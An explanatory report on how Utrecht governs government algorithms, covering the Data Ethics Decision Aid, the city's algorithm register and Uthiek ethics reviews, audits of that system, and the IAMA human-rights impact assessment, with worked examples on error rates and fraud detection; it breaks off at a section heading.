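# Algorithm governance in Utrecht and the founding of PauseAI

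## How Utrecht began reviewing government algorithms: the Data Ethics Decision Aid

Utrecht, the fourth-largest city in the Netherlands, has two separate efforts to govern artificial intelligence (AI). The municipality and researchers at Utrecht University have built tools for reviewing the algorithms that government uses. PauseAI, a campaign group that began in the city in May 2023, wants an international halt to training the most powerful AI systems. The oldest of the review tools is the Data Ethics Decision Aid (DEDA), a poster and handbook that guide a group through the ethical questions in a data or AI project. The Data School, a research and teaching group at the university, developed it. DEDA predates the city's algorithm register, the reviews by its digital-ethics team Uthiek and the human-rights assessment known as the IAMA.

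An algorithm is a series of steps that turns data into a result. Governments use algorithms to time traffic lights and to assess who qualifies for benefits. Some algorithms follow fixed rules that officials create by translating a policy into a decision tree, and a reader of the tree can trace why a case came out as it did. In machine learning, the rules come from training, which adjusts a model's internal weights on data until its predictions are accurate. People don't have to write the rules, but they often can't explain a particular outcome. In the current *Data Ethics Decision Aid Handbook* (2026), the Data School warns that models of either type are rarely free of values, because somebody has to attach a judgement such as "risk of fraud" to a number.

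The childcare benefits scandal made that danger a national political issue. Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded that many repay large sums. From 2013 it used a self-learning risk model that treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

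Dutch and European rules classify such systems differently. In the Dutch national register, an "impactful algorithm" is one that has direct legal effects or influences how government categorises a person or group. A "high-risk AI system" is one in a category that carries special duties under the EU's AI Act. Many impactful algorithms fall outside that category, and some, probably including a benefits decision tree that officials wrote by hand, fall outside the Act's definition of AI. Since May 2018, EU privacy law has also required a Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) wherever the processing of personal data poses a high privacy risk, whatever technique is used.

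### From interviews to a poster

In 2014 and 2015 the Dutch national government handed municipalities most social welfare tasks, including youth services, care for chronically ill and elderly residents, and help for the unemployed. According to Siffels, van den Berg and colleagues (2022), in *Public Values and Technological Change*, municipalities did not get extra resources for these tasks and often saw data analysis as the most efficient way to cope.

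Privacy law covered only part of what could go wrong. Franzke, Muis and Schäfer (2021) point out in *Data Ethics Decision Aid (DEDA)* that a DPIA checks compliance but does not examine the values that a project carries or changes. The cases on people's minds at the time raised both legal and ethical concerns. Before the childcare scandal became a national affair, the university's announcement, *Utrecht Data School develops Data Ethics Decision Aid*, cited software at Michigan's unemployment agency that wrongly identified people as receiving welfare illegally, unmonitored experiments with the records of 11 million Dutch taxpayers, and Dutch cities that let companies track people through the streets by their phones' wifi signals.

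Martin Jansen, who ran data-driven management at the municipality, commissioned the research. Aline Franzke developed the tool with a group of applied-ethics students, and Mirko Tobias Schäfer, a researcher at what was then Utrecht Data School, supervised the work. They started with eight interviews in December 2015 and January 2016, mostly with municipal staff such as data analysts, a privacy officer and a security officer. The first prototype looked too much like a generic list of values and gave little help with actual projects. Two focus groups with the same civil servants led the team to redesign it for group discussion, as a poster large enough to cover a table. Ten researchers tried a stable version in November 2016, and the school released version 1.0 in March 2017.

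### What happens in a session

The organiser picks one of the organisation's own data projects and invites people from different disciplines. A typical group might include a data analyst, a data protection officer, a policy adviser and the project manager. Four to eight people work on each poster, and a session lasts three to four hours. According to the web page *Data Ethics Decision Aid (DEDA)*, the school's workshops take up to 25 people, who can split into groups.

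Someone first summarises the case, and the participants write down the values that matter to them. They then work through technical questions on data sources, algorithms, anonymisation, visualisation, and access and reuse. At this stage, the group may discover that a harmless-looking field in its data is a proxy for a legally protected characteristic. The Data School's example is "low literacy", which can indicate a person's origin. The group also discusses how far staff may depart from the algorithm's output, since people tend to accept a computer's answer too readily (automation bias).

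The green questions deal with society: privacy, bias, transparent communication, the organisation and future scenarios. One of the handbook's examples is a system that plans police patrols. More reported crime in a neighbourhood brings more patrols, the extra officers find more crime, and the new reports bring still more patrols, while other neighbourhoods go unobserved. Another is an office entry system that managers later use to track individual employees. When nobody can answer a question, the group writes it down as an action point. If the discussion reveals a high privacy risk, a DPIA has to follow.

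The participants then return to the values they noted at the start. Each in turn sticks a value on the part of the poster where the project reflects it best, and explains the choice. Some values will not fit anywhere. That may not matter for a value like "loyalty", which has little to do with an anonymous count of passers-by, but if the missing value is transparency, the group has to discuss what to change in the project. Four closing questions lead to the follow-up steps. The poster with its sticky notes can serve as the basis for a report, including why the team decided against certain things.

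In the version of the aid that Franzke and colleagues describe, the questions run in a spiral, so nobody can read all of them from one chair. Participants have to read them aloud to one another, which the designers hoped would loosen the hierarchy between bosses and employees. They also required a facilitator for a first session, because they feared that teams working alone would look for loopholes and rush through by postponing whatever they could not resolve.

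### What changed between versions

Version 1.0 of Utrecht Data School's *Data Ethics Decision Aid* (2017) had 29 numbered questions and ended with short accounts of moral relativism, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, Kantianism and moral particularism. The team was to consider its project in light of these theories. The ten researchers managed this well, but civil servants found it too complex and at times confusing, so version 2.0 replaced the theories with a comparison between the project and the organisation's own values.

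The change made the tool easier to use, but it also removed the moral theories, which had let participants judge a project by standards other than their employer's. The 2017 guide, for instance, included a Kantian objection to tracking people's phones without their consent, however much the data might improve public transport. An organisation that tests a project against its own stated values may find the test easier to pass.

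Version 4.0, which appeared in February 2026, has at least eight questions about algorithms, up from three in version 2.0 and one two-part question in 2017. Since version 2.0, the school has also added passages on AI literacy, the loss of staff skills as technology takes over specialised work, control over data held with outside suppliers, and energy use.

The Data School and the publisher DPG Media are also developing a version for media companies, which Utrecht University (2025) said they would complete by the end of that year for use from 2026. The aid may be harder to use in companies than in municipalities. Franzke and colleagues found that commercial partners often had difficulty naming any values they shared, and at one company workshop a participant proposed pretending, for the sake of efficiency, that the clients did not matter.

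### Why an error rate involves a value judgement

The questions on algorithms now also cover a model's errors. For models that sort cases into "yes" and "no", the Data School gives three measures. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. Recall is the share of truly positive cases that the model flags. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model gets right.

In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 households break a benefit rule. A model flags 100 households, 30 of which break the rule. It therefore misses 20 rule-breakers, wrongly flags 70 households and correctly leaves 880 unflagged.

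- Precision: 30 / (30 + 70) = 30%
- Recall: 30 / (30 + 20) = 60%
- Accuracy: (30 + 880) / 1,000 = 91%

An official could truthfully report that the model is right 91% of the time, even though seven out of ten households it flags have done nothing wrong. Accuracy is an especially poor guide when rule-breakers are this rare, because a model that flagged nobody would be right 95% of the time.

Most models of this kind also let their operators choose how readily the model flags a case. The table compares the example with other settings, which are also invented.

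| Setting | Flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 50 | undefined | 0% | 95% |
| Cautious | 40 | 20 | 30 | 50% | 40% | 95% |
| The example above | 100 | 70 | 20 | 30% | 60% | 91% |
| Eager | 250 | 205 | 5 | 18% | 90% | 79% |

A municipality that cares most about catching rule-breakers will prefer the eager setting, which puts 205 compliant households under suspicion, while one that cares most about avoiding false accusations will choose the cautious setting, which misses 30 rule-breakers. Statistics cannot settle how many false accusations one missed case is worth. That depends partly on what happens after a household is flagged, since a friendly letter does far less damage than stopping payments. The three measures also do not show who the 70 wrongly flagged households are. The percentages would be the same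 if nearly all of them lived in one neighbourhood, so a team would need separate fairness measurements to notice. The handbook contains no minimum scores, so the people taking part in the review have to make the choice.

### Evidence from surveys and workshops

Franzke and colleagues tried to measure whether DEDA makes people more aware of ethical problems. At 12 workshops in 2018 and early 2019, participants rated themselves before and after the session on five statements, such as "I know the benefits and pitfalls of data projects". Across the 136 surveys, ratings rose on all five statements, and they rose most among people who had rated themselves low at the start.

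This evidence is weak. Participants graded their own knowledge after a session guided by a member of the school, and the authors report no comparison group and no figures for the size of the gain. People who start with little knowledge also have the most room to improve. The authors concede that the answers are subjective and that they know too little about how DEDA works when other people use it. They also cite a small 2019 study by Van Wijk, who compared three cases, at a municipality, a ministry and a health organisation, and held eight interviews. Van Wijk found that DEDA structured people's reflection and made data ethics concrete, and recommended presenting it more clearly as a tool for use before a project starts.

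The school has also used DEDA for research. Siffels and colleagues, a team that included Schäfer, used the sessions to observe municipalities at work. By then the school had held workshops with more than sixty organisations, and the team analysed its field notes from eleven of them. At least two researchers attended each session to moderate and to record what participants said, how they justified their choices and how they dealt with one another. More than one person then coded the notes by theme. The team organised the material with a framework from the public-management scholar Mark Moore, who holds that public managers create value only when their aims fit their organisation's capacities and have the support of politicians and the public.

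Weak data skills stifled the ethical discussion. Participants from one large municipality did not understand the concept of anonymisation. In another case, the only reason anyone could give for using certain techniques was that a hired firm had recommended them. One data protection officer first heard of a project when he arrived at the workshop. The researchers also saw political choices treated as technical ones. A large government organisation wanted to modernise its website and considered tailoring the pages to each visitor. The participants realised only during the discussion that citizens would then no longer have equal access to government information. They concluded that they had no mandate to decide this and that politicians should.

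Encouragingly, the notes also show that civil servants generally put residents first. In a small municipality that hoped to predict which residents would fall into debt, the participants repeatedly discussed how residents would feel if someone came to their door unannounced to offer help.

The researchers' double role affects how far these observations can be trusted. They charge for the workshops, and the fees fund the research. They admit that shaping their clients' projects makes them "complicit", and argue that it also shows them more than an outsider would see. Both points are fair. But the clients chose the projects and the participants, so the eleven sessions are not a representative sample of Dutch local government. And when a moderator helps a group to recognise an ethical issue, it is hard to tell from the notes what the group would have noticed without help. The unflattering findings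 about DEDA itself are the most believable, because the school had little commercial reason to publish them.

### Reviewing a system after its launch

Siffels and colleagues saw each project only once, usually near its start, and do not know what the organisations did with their decisions. This is a serious gap because an algorithm can pass a review and go wrong later. Franzke and colleagues had already noted that a self-learning system may come to differ from the one reviewed, and that a model built around one council's political values may need changing after an election.

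*AI auditing through performance appraisals* (2025), published in the academic journal *AI & Society*, proposes one way to fill the gap. The paper draws on work with two Dutch supervisory authorities, one for food and consumer products and one for digital infrastructure, and reports an urgent need there for regular documentation of AI systems. It argues that organisations already keep personnel files and appraise their staff, so they could use the same routines for their AI. Utrecht University describes the Data School's version as a questionnaire in four parts. Reviewers ask whether the system's tasks or code have changed, what mistakes it has made, who is responsible for it and what became of earlier concerns, and whether a better method now exists. The Data School's *Performance review for AI* adds changes in the law and in social norms, which can make an algorithm unsuitable even if nobody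 has changed it. It is not yet clear whether the idea is viable, and *AI auditing through performance appraisals* asks other researchers to examine it critically.

Utrecht University also ran a much broader four-year research programme, Governing the Digital Society, with forty to fifty researchers from law, information science, philosophy, education and other fields. Their book, *Governing the Digital Society* (2025), covers online platforms, AI, and the public values behind decisions by people and machines. In *Introduction*, the editors, van Dijck, van Es and colleagues (2025), ask how digital technologies govern societies and how societies should govern the technologies. They hold that nobody can buy public values "off the shelf" and install them in a system, because privacy may conflict with security, or fairness with efficiency, and the people concerned have to negotiate. DEDA rests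 on much the same view. In a chapter on generative AI, Fabian Ferrari sets a more demanding standard for oversight: outsiders should be able to observe a system, inspect it and have it modified, none of which a DEDA session allows them to do.

### Whether a discussion can stop a bad project

The main objection to DEDA is that the organisation requests the workshop, most of the participants work on the project, and nobody present is required to stop any of the work.

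Franzke and colleagues say DEDA is meant to raise awareness and structure a conversation, and they insist that it is not a checklist. Siffels and colleagues tell participants that a session can show where problems lie but cannot certify a project or replace a political debate about it. The sessions in the 2021 paper ended with participants deciding whether to continue, and on what conditions, but neither group of researchers reports a team that decided to stop. The website team came closest, by passing its decision to people who had the authority to say no.

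Timing explains part of this. Franzke and colleagues want sessions held while a team can still change the design. Siffels and colleagues attended some held so late that only the way the project was presented could change. A few participants used the ethical problems they had just found to present the project better, for example by calling it a pilot. Such a session can do harm by making a project look respectable and helping to keep the argument away from politicians, a practice that critics call "ethics washing".

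Making the discussion compulsory does not solve the problem either. The council of one large municipality required an ethical assessment of every data project, and project managers there called the workshop a *moetje*, something you just have to do. The moderators struggled to get them to consider whether the project should start at all.

Franzke and colleagues suggest that journalists, council members and citizens could ask to see the written record of how a team reached its decisions, which would put outside pressure on the project. This is the best answer to the objection, but it assumes that the team kept proper notes and that outsiders know the project exists.

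## The municipality's algorithm register and ethics reviews

Utrecht lists several dozen of its algorithms in the national Algorithm Register, a public website where Dutch government bodies describe the algorithms they use. Nearly all of Utrecht's entries mention a review by Uthiek, the municipality's digital-ethics team.

### What a register entry contains

*Removal declarations* is one of the simpler entries in the Algorithm Register. "Removal" is a machine translation and means moving house. Since February 2024, software has checked the forms on which people report a move within or to Utrecht. Labels at the top of the entry give its category ("impactful algorithms"), status ("in use") and impact assessment ("Uthiek").

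The municipality wants to process these forms faster, according to the register's fields on goals, considerations and human intervention. The software runs a fixed set of checks, such as whether the person is already registered at the new address, and automatically approves a form that passes all of them. It cannot refuse a move, because any other form goes to a digital "waiting room", where a Civil Affairs officer assesses it by hand.

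The legal basis is the Personal Records Act. The data include names, current and future addresses, and the family ties of people who move together. The supplier, Centric Public Solutions, developed the checks, and municipal staff then configured them. Under risk management, the city lists the data scientists, advisers and security officers who oversee the system, and reports that monitoring has revealed no unwanted effects so far.

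A resident can learn a fair amount from the entry, but it is vague about risk. It states that an ethics review identified the risks, but does not name them. The most obvious harm is delay for people whose forms end up in the waiting room, and the entry gives no figures on how many do or how long they wait. The city also does not explain how it looked for unwanted effects. According to the entry, a "Utrecht ethics committee" made sure that the checks favour no group of residents. This is presumably the Uthiek team, since the city's managers had decided against a committee. The review is available on request.

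### From lamp posts to welfare

A January 2026 copy of the Algorithm Register's *Municipality of Utrecht* page contains 45 entries, seven of them for algorithms no longer in use. Some of the active algorithms plan when to empty waste containers or where to send road sweepers. Others calculate welfare benefits, match unemployed residents with vacancies, or look for buildings that criminals may be using for the drug trade. Those no longer in use include a burglary predictor, an anti-fraud algorithm and two systems from the coronavirus period.

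Forty entries mention both Uthiek and a privacy assessment (DPIA). Four mention only Uthiek, and the entry for Gem, the website's chatbot, mentions only a DPIA. None mention the IAMA, the Dutch human-rights assessment for algorithms.

All 45 algorithms are labelled "impactful", including one that predicts where birds will be and another that works out when lamp posts need replacing. The label doesn't help residents identify which algorithms could affect their income or lead to an inspector visiting their home.

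### From the city's register to the national one

Utrecht began working on rules for algorithms when EU privacy law took effect in 2018, according to *Onderzoeksplan algoritmes* (2025), a research plan by the city's independent audit office, Rekenkamer Utrecht. The municipality joined other public bodies in a consortium that wanted a uniform register. It presented its own register in October 2020, more than two years before the national government launched the first version of its register in December 2022. In June 2023 the council received a letter about bringing the city's register into line with the national standards.

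The move left old copies of the register online. In March 2025 the audit office found 41 Utrecht algorithms in the national register, which was the most current version. The copy on the national open-data site dated from April 2022, and the one on the city's own site was from May 2023.

Bagchi (2025) reported in *AVG Onderzoek*, for the digital-rights organisation Bits of Freedom, that registration was still voluntary in November 2025. The audit office had written in March that a legal duty to register was coming. Bagchi counted the entries of the ten largest municipalities, and the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) has newer figures for 5 June 2026.

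| Municipality | Bagchi, 2025 | Algorithm Register, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 66 | 69 |
| Utrecht | 41 | 45 |
| The Hague | 37 | 43 |
| Rotterdam | 18 | 28 |
| Groningen | 15 | 15 |
| Tilburg | 13 | 13 |
| Eindhoven | 2 | 6 |
| Almere | 1 | 15 |
| Breda | 0 | 2 |
| Nijmegen | 0 | 4 |

These numbers reflect municipalities' willingness to register algorithms at least as much as their use of them. Rotterdam had 18 entries when Bagchi counted, although its own audit office had identified at least 60 advanced and possibly risky algorithms. Breda had none, although journalists had found in 2024 that it combined data on residents of poor neighbourhoods without a legal basis to look for fraud. Nearly all municipalities use algorithms for parking control, but only some register them.

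The national register grew from 1,034 descriptions in July 2025 to 1,450 in June 2026, while the number of participating organisations rose only from 471 to 513. Most of the growth probably came from organisations that had already joined. Among Utrecht's neighbours, Nieuwegein had not joined by June 2026, and Houten had joined but published nothing. The Dutch data protection authority, the AP, says smaller organisations lag because they have little capacity for controlling new technology, and it has urged the national government to invest in the register.

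Nobody knows how many algorithms are missing from the register, since there is no complete list to compare it with. Utrecht does well compared with the Dutch government, which gave some insight into only 2% of its algorithmic decision-making, according to a 2024 estimate by the Open State Foundation, a group that promotes government transparency.

### How a Uthiek review works

The ethics reviews came from political promises. The city's governing coalition of 2018 to 2022 agreed to assess the ethics of projects that raised privacy questions, and the chief information officer's office set up Uthiek in 2020 to do this. In its digital strategy for 2021 to 2025, the city promised attention to fundamental rights and ethics in every digital project. The next coalition, for 2022 to 2026, promised to be extremely cautious with algorithms and not to encourage discrimination through technology. It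 also promised a committee to advise on the ethics of new technology.

Gemeente Utrecht's *Doelmatigheids- en doeltreffendheidsonderzoek Utrechtse ethiek* (2024), an internal audit of the team's efficiency and effectiveness, describes how the reviews work. The person responsible for a project meets members of the team, and together they discuss its ethical dilemmas using eight values:

- privacy
- autonomy
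- human dignity
- health
- justice
- safety
- control over technology
- power relations

The last of these covers much more than privacy. Bagchi gives the example of an algorithm that changes the balance of power between the municipality and a resident. Bagchi also traces the method to the city's collaboration with Utrecht Data School.

Three outside advisers can attend the reviews or answer questions. They are Utrecht residents who work on digital ethics professionally or academically, and the city does not pay them. After the meeting, the team writes a report with its advice. The people running the project then decide for themselves whether they can explain their work well to the public and what to do next. As in a DEDA session, nobody at the meeting has the power to stop the project.

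### The internal audit of January 2024

Dutch law requires a municipality's executive to examine periodically whether its policies are efficient and effective. Utrecht's executive leaves this work to an internal audit department. Three auditors read Uthiek's policy documents, analysed its data, held interviews and examined four reviews from 2022. Their criteria included DEDA's handbook and a guide from the association of Dutch municipalities. The sample of reviews was small, and the auditors worked for the organisation they were assessing, but they were critical of it.

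Project owners from different departments said the reviews had made them more aware of ethical questions, and the outside advisers admired what the team had achieved in a short time. This evidence, much like the evidence for DEDA, is the participants' own opinion.

The city reported far more reviews than the team had recorded. The team's records showed 7 reviews in 2020, 24 in 2021 and 23 in 2022, or 54 in total, against a target of at least 50 a year. By August 2023 it had done another 15. The city's annual action plans said it had reached 50 in both 2021 and 2022, and its 2022 accounts listed 105 for that year alone. The auditors called this "overselling" and warned that it could lead managers to make bad decisions.

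Managers blamed poor record-keeping. They said the team had organised its files better since September 2023 and could already show more reviews than the auditors had been able to count, but they gave no new total. To support the figure of 105 reviews for 2022, the team would have needed to find 82 more. Even if 105 was really a running total since 2020, 51 were missing. Managers also wrote that the report was missing altogether in only a few cases, so better filing is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

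The target of fifty reviews a year was probably unrealistic. The team would have had to complete about one a week while also running workshops for colleagues and answering council questions. During the audit, it had seven people, all with other duties, who together made up 2.3 full-time equivalents. By November 2023 it had five people and 1.6 full-time equivalents. No one on the team was in charge, and the senior manager above it had too many other responsibilities to follow its progress. Managers conceded that part-time work was not ideal, but said it had been the most feasible arrangement so far. They promised written role descriptions and targets that matched the available staff.

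The auditors also questioned whether all relevant projects reached the team. The policy did not specify when a review was compulsory, most project owners came through informal contacts, and the team could not show that it knew of every digital project. Managers agreed that some projects started without ethical advice. They had tried to rely more on formal channels in 2023, which had reduced the number of reviews.

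When a review did take place, nobody checked systematically what became of the advice. The team's policy required it to follow up and project leaders to report back, but the auditors found no evidence that either happened. Managers replied that team members asked colleagues about progress when they ran into them at the office, but didn't record the answers. They promised to make a documented check a fixed part of the process. This was the most important promise in the reply, because without such a check the city cannot tell whether its reviews change anything.

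The policy existed only as draft version 0.5, and neither the municipality's top management nor the executive had formally adopted it. The managers said that two senior officials had considered adoption unnecessary. They now planned to update the policy and have it adopted in the second quarter of 2024. The draft made the law the starting point of every review, but in several cases staff had carried out the DPIA only afterwards or not at all. The managers defended the change of approach, saying that the conversation worked better when it began with a project's purpose and the means of achieving it. That may be true, but it does not justify skipping a DPIA that the law requires.

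### The dispute over an ethics committee

Sixteen months after the coalition promised an advisory committee, Uthiek's policy still contained no plan for one. Managers replied that they had deliberately chosen a group of outside advisers instead, because they did not want a committee to have the last word. They thought the people closest to a project should take responsibility for its ethics, and that a committee with the power to decide might know too little about the case. They said this was happening in some other municipalities, but did not name any.

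The argument has some force, since staff who can leave the ethics to a committee may stop thinking about it themselves. But it doesn't apply to what had been proposed, because both the coalition agreement and the auditors described a committee that advises. The auditors asked for a clear purpose, set procedures, lines of accountability and written agreements with the outside members. At the time, the team invited advisers from the information office's own network, based on who was free rather than who had the right expertise. Managers answered that the advisers were volunteers with limited time, that the team always involved them in high-impact cases, and that everyone had agreed on expectations in October 2023.

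Groningen's ethics committee is independent but does not make the decisions. Bagchi reports that the committee advises the city's executive and has warned it against becoming dependent on Microsoft if it adopts the company's AI assistant.

### Which promises the city kept

One of the four sampled reviews revealed an error in the city's algorithm register. In June 2022, Uthiek reviewed an algorithm that looks for housing sites, but according to the register, no ethics review had taken place because the project had started before Uthiek began its assessments. Managers pointed out that Uthiek does not run the register, and that the responsible member of the executive had promised in October 2023 to have it updated.

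The city eventually corrected this. The January 2026 copy of the national register lists both Uthiek and a DPIA for the housing-sites algorithm. Of the 45 entries, 43 had last changed on 5 September or 31 October 2025.

The city's audit office, Rekenkamer Utrecht, then examined the whole system. It hired the consultancy PBLQ, which interviewed municipal staff and studied five impactful algorithms in detail. In a December 2025 press release, *Risicobeheersing bij gebruik algoritmes moet beter*, the office praised the city for having a register when many municipalities still had none. But it found the information on matters such as risk inadequate, and it could not tell what criteria the city used to class an algorithm as impactful.

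It also found that the municipality still did not properly track whether departments made the improvements that ethics reviews recommended. Managers had promised to do so by the end of 2024. The press release does not mention two other matters from the 2024 audit, the formal adoption of Uthiek's policy and the team's staffing.

The city had mostly not put its other rules into practice. Departments managed risks in their own ways, often without checking whether their measures worked, and staff had too little training. The city wants a person to make every decision, but one of the algorithms the researchers came across worked without any human involvement. The audit office did not name it. The register describes at least two systems that approve applications automatically, one for house moves and one for basic parking permits. These are probably among the least harmful uses of automation, because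 people get what they asked for and an official handles the difficult cases or the appeals. If the city considers such exceptions acceptable, it could write them into its rules.

The council was poorly placed to notice any of this because it received only general information and the city had set no specific goals for its use of algorithms by which to measure progress. Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Rapport ‘Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes’* (2025), a one-page summary of the investigation, recommends a better register, clearer reporting to the council, more central control of risks, and making Uthiek reviews less optional. The last recommendation is hard to reconcile with the managers' principle that project owners decide for themselves. It is also risky, since the Data School's researchers had seen staff elsewhere treat a compulsory ethics workshop as a chore.

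The council adopted the recommendations unanimously in January 2026, according to *Enerverend en leerzaam* (2026), the annual report of the audit office Rekenkamer Utrecht. The executive drew up a plan of action, and the audit office intended to respond to it during the year.

### What Bits of Freedom found in the city's files

A register entry can state that a DPIA exists without showing how good it is. Bagchi tried to judge the quality of the assessments by requesting them. Bits of Freedom used the Dutch open-government law to ask the ten largest municipalities for every impact assessment of algorithms that profile people or detect fraud in social services and law enforcement. Only Amsterdam, Groningen, Nijmegen and Utrecht supplied documents that Bagchi could use, covering eleven algorithms. Amsterdam and Utrecht released by far the most, and both volunteered relevant files outside the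 request.

Utrecht released some unflattering documents, including a set about *Zicht op Ondermijning* ("insight into subversion"), an interior ministry project that many municipalities use to look for signs of organised crime. The project uses data about people's debts, school careers and contacts with the police, and about relatives and others in the same household. Utrecht cited an article of the Municipalities Act on keeping public order as the legal basis. Bagchi considers this article far too general to justify using so much personal data. The project also relied on an exemption for statistical research, although the results were ultimately meant for law enforcement, which the exemption does not cover.

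Bagchi raised a similar objection to a project that targets abuses by property owners. Utrecht had blacked out the legal basis on which the police process criminal records for the project. The city also cited an agreement between the participating organisations, but such an agreement cannot replace a law. Nor did the city explain why it was one of the bodies allowed to handle such records.

These are the legal views of a campaign organisation, not of a court or a regulator. Bagchi also chose the most intrusive kinds of algorithm, so the results are weak evidence about algorithms used for waste collection or parking. Still, the objections are specific and concern systems that appear to have passed the city's checks. In January 2026 the register listed two algorithms from *Zicht op Ondermijning* as in use, each with "Uthiek, DPIA" beside it.

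Bagchi wants registration to be compulsory and wants municipalities to publish their assessments without waiting for a request. Utrecht kept some details of the property project secret so that rogue landlords could not learn how to evade it. Bagchi accepts that reason in some cases but thinks municipalities also use it as an excuse. Publishing the assessments would at least save time. The law gives a municipality four weeks to decide on a request, or six with an extension, and Utrecht overran the limit by three to four months.

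## The human-rights impact assessment for algorithms: method and results

Researchers at Utrecht University wrote the Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes (IAMA), which project teams use to work out which fundamental rights an algorithm affects and whether its benefits justify the harm. Unlike a DEDA session, an IAMA must end with written advice from the team on whether to use the algorithm at all. None of the municipality of Utrecht's register entries mention the IAMA.

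### Who made the IAMA, and how it differs from other assessments

The Dutch interior ministry commissioned the *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (IAMA) from Utrecht University. Janneke Gerards, a professor of law, wrote the first version in 2021 with Mirko Tobias Schäfer, Arthur Vankan and Iris Muis. The English translation is called the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA). Version 2 came out in February 2026. Gerards, Muis and colleagues (2026) write that they want to stop public bodies from introducing algorithms before anyone has properly examined the consequences.

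Two other assessments overlap with the IAMA. The DPIA focuses on personal data, but an algorithm can also treat groups unequally or make a decision hard to contest. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), and the IAMA is one way to carry it out.

| | DPIA | FRIA | IAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | EU privacy law | EU AI Act | Dutch interior ministry |
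| Used for | Personal data processing with a high privacy risk | High-risk AI in public services | Impactful algorithms and high-risk AI |
| Main subject | Data protection | Likely harm to people, and measures against it | All fundamental rights, and whether the algorithm is justified |

### Parts 1 to 3: why, what and how

Gerards and colleagues recommend a group of four to seven people in one room, including at least a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer. The work takes about five hours, spread over several sessions, plus the lawyer's research. In their guidance, *Toelichtingsdocument Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes*, Gerards, Muis and colleagues (2026) add that at least two participants should understand the technology, so that the group does not rely on one person's word.

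In part 1 ("why?"), the team defines the problem, ranks its goals and lists the public values at stake. If the AI Act bans the system, the assessment ends there. An algorithm that intervenes in people's lives needs a clear legal basis for the task it serves. The team then records who is responsible for developing, using and maintaining the algorithm, and how the organisation could get rid of it later.

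Part 2 ("what?") covers the technology and the data. For hand-written rules, the team examines where the rules came from and what assumptions they contain. For a trained model, it examines whether the training data represent the people the organisation will use the model on. The team also chooses a measure of quality and decides what score is good enough. The IAMA sets no minimum scores, but a team that writes down its own standard beforehand will find it harder to lower that standard later.

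Part 3 ("how?") deals with what happens to the output. The team describes which decisions follow from it, whether staff can depart from it, and how employees and residents can report problems. The team also identifies the people affected, the harm they may suffer, and whether they have a say or can opt out.

### Part 4: testing the effect on fundamental rights

The team begins part 4 by brainstorming every right the algorithm might protect or harm, then keeps only those it would realistically affect. Equal treatment, data protection, and procedural rights, including good administration, nearly always matter. Gerards and colleagues suggest adding one or two rights that fit the policy area. For instance, an algorithm that searches social media for calls to riot affects freedom of expression and the right to demonstrate.

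The lawyer then looks for specific legislation and case law on each right. If these settle whether the infringement is justified, the team skips to part 5, because a legislature or court has already decided the matter. Specific laws often leave gaps. For example, Dutch equal-treatment statutes do not always cover one-sided government acts such as fines, although their ban on racial discrimination covers social security. Where no statute applies, the team uses the constitution and human-rights treaties and continues with the remaining steps.

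It next rates the infringement as light, medium or serious, based on how close the affected aspect of the right is to the right's core and how deep the intrusion is.

| | Shallow intrusion | Deep intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the core of the right | Light | Often medium |
| Close to the core of the right | Often medium | Serious |

The core of privacy is personal autonomy and human dignity. Gerards and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that uses data on people's sexual behaviour to decide who may donate blood. Sexual identity is close to that core, and someone the algorithm rejects cannot donate at all, so the infringement is serious. An app that uses anonymous data to suggest a quieter cycle route is a light infringement, because the choice is minor and cyclists can ignore the advice. Discrimination on grounds such as race or sex is almost always serious, regardless of other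 factors.

The rating determines how strict the last two tests are. For effectiveness, the team estimates how likely the algorithm is to achieve the goals from part 1. A light infringement can be acceptable even if the benefits are quite uncertain, but a serious one requires thorough research. For necessity, the team looks for less harmful ways to reach the same goals and for changes that would reduce the infringement. After each test, the team decides whether using the algorithm is reasonable given the rating. If not, it stops part 4 and goes "back to the drawing board".

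The rating is the method's weak point. Gerards and colleagues admit that nobody can determine objectively how important a right is, and they rely on the team to reach a shared judgement. But the team may well want its project to go ahead, and a lower rating makes both later tests easier to pass.

In part 5, the team weighs all the interests together, including costs and effects on society that involve no fundamental right. It then advises for or against the algorithm, with conditions. Unlike in a Uthiek review, a senior official or politician makes the decision and must explicitly accept or reject any remaining risks.

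### An illustration: fraud detection in Overvecht

Utrecht used an anti-fraud algorithm, since discontinued, in a project in the Overvecht neighbourhood. The following hypothetical assessment illustrates the method, and the details of the algorithm are assumed. Suppose that a trained model combines municipal records on 1,000 households receiving benefits and selects some for a home visit. As in the invented example used earlier to explain precision and recall, 50 households break a rule, and the model flags 100 households, 30 of which break a rule.

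In part 1, "fighting fraud" would be too vague a goal. The team can test a goal such as "finding at least half of the rule-breakers with no more than 100 visits", which the model achieves. The team would also have to explain why the project covers only Overvecht. In part 2, it might discover that the training data came from earlier investigations. If inspectors had concentrated on Overvecht, those data would be skewed in the same way as the crime reports in DEDA's police-patrol example. In part 3, the team would establish whether an official may cancel a visit and how a resident can find out why inspectors came.

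For part 4, the three usual rights apply, as does respect for the home. The project would almost certainly need a DPIA, so the team would interrupt the IAMA to carry one out. The lawyer would check whether any data field was a proxy for ethnic origin. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI, a national system that linked government records to look for fraud, violated the right to private life, partly because it was not transparent enough. The team would apply the court's reasoning first, which might end the assessment.

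If the law did not settle the matter, the team would probably rate unannounced home visits as a serious infringement. A letter asking for a missing document would be less serious, perhaps a medium infringement.

In the effectiveness test, the team would then have to address the 70 visits to households that had done nothing wrong. Random visits would require no profiling and single out no group, although 100 of them would find only five rule-breakers on average and disturb 95 compliant households. The city could also write to all 1,000 households to explain the rules, which might correct honest mistakes without any visits. Unless the team had good evidence that such alternatives would fail, it could not call the algorithm necessary and would have to rethink the project. If it did have that evidence, the responsible politician would still have to decide in part 5 whether finding 30 rule-breakers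 was worth 70 mistaken visits.

### The 15 pilots

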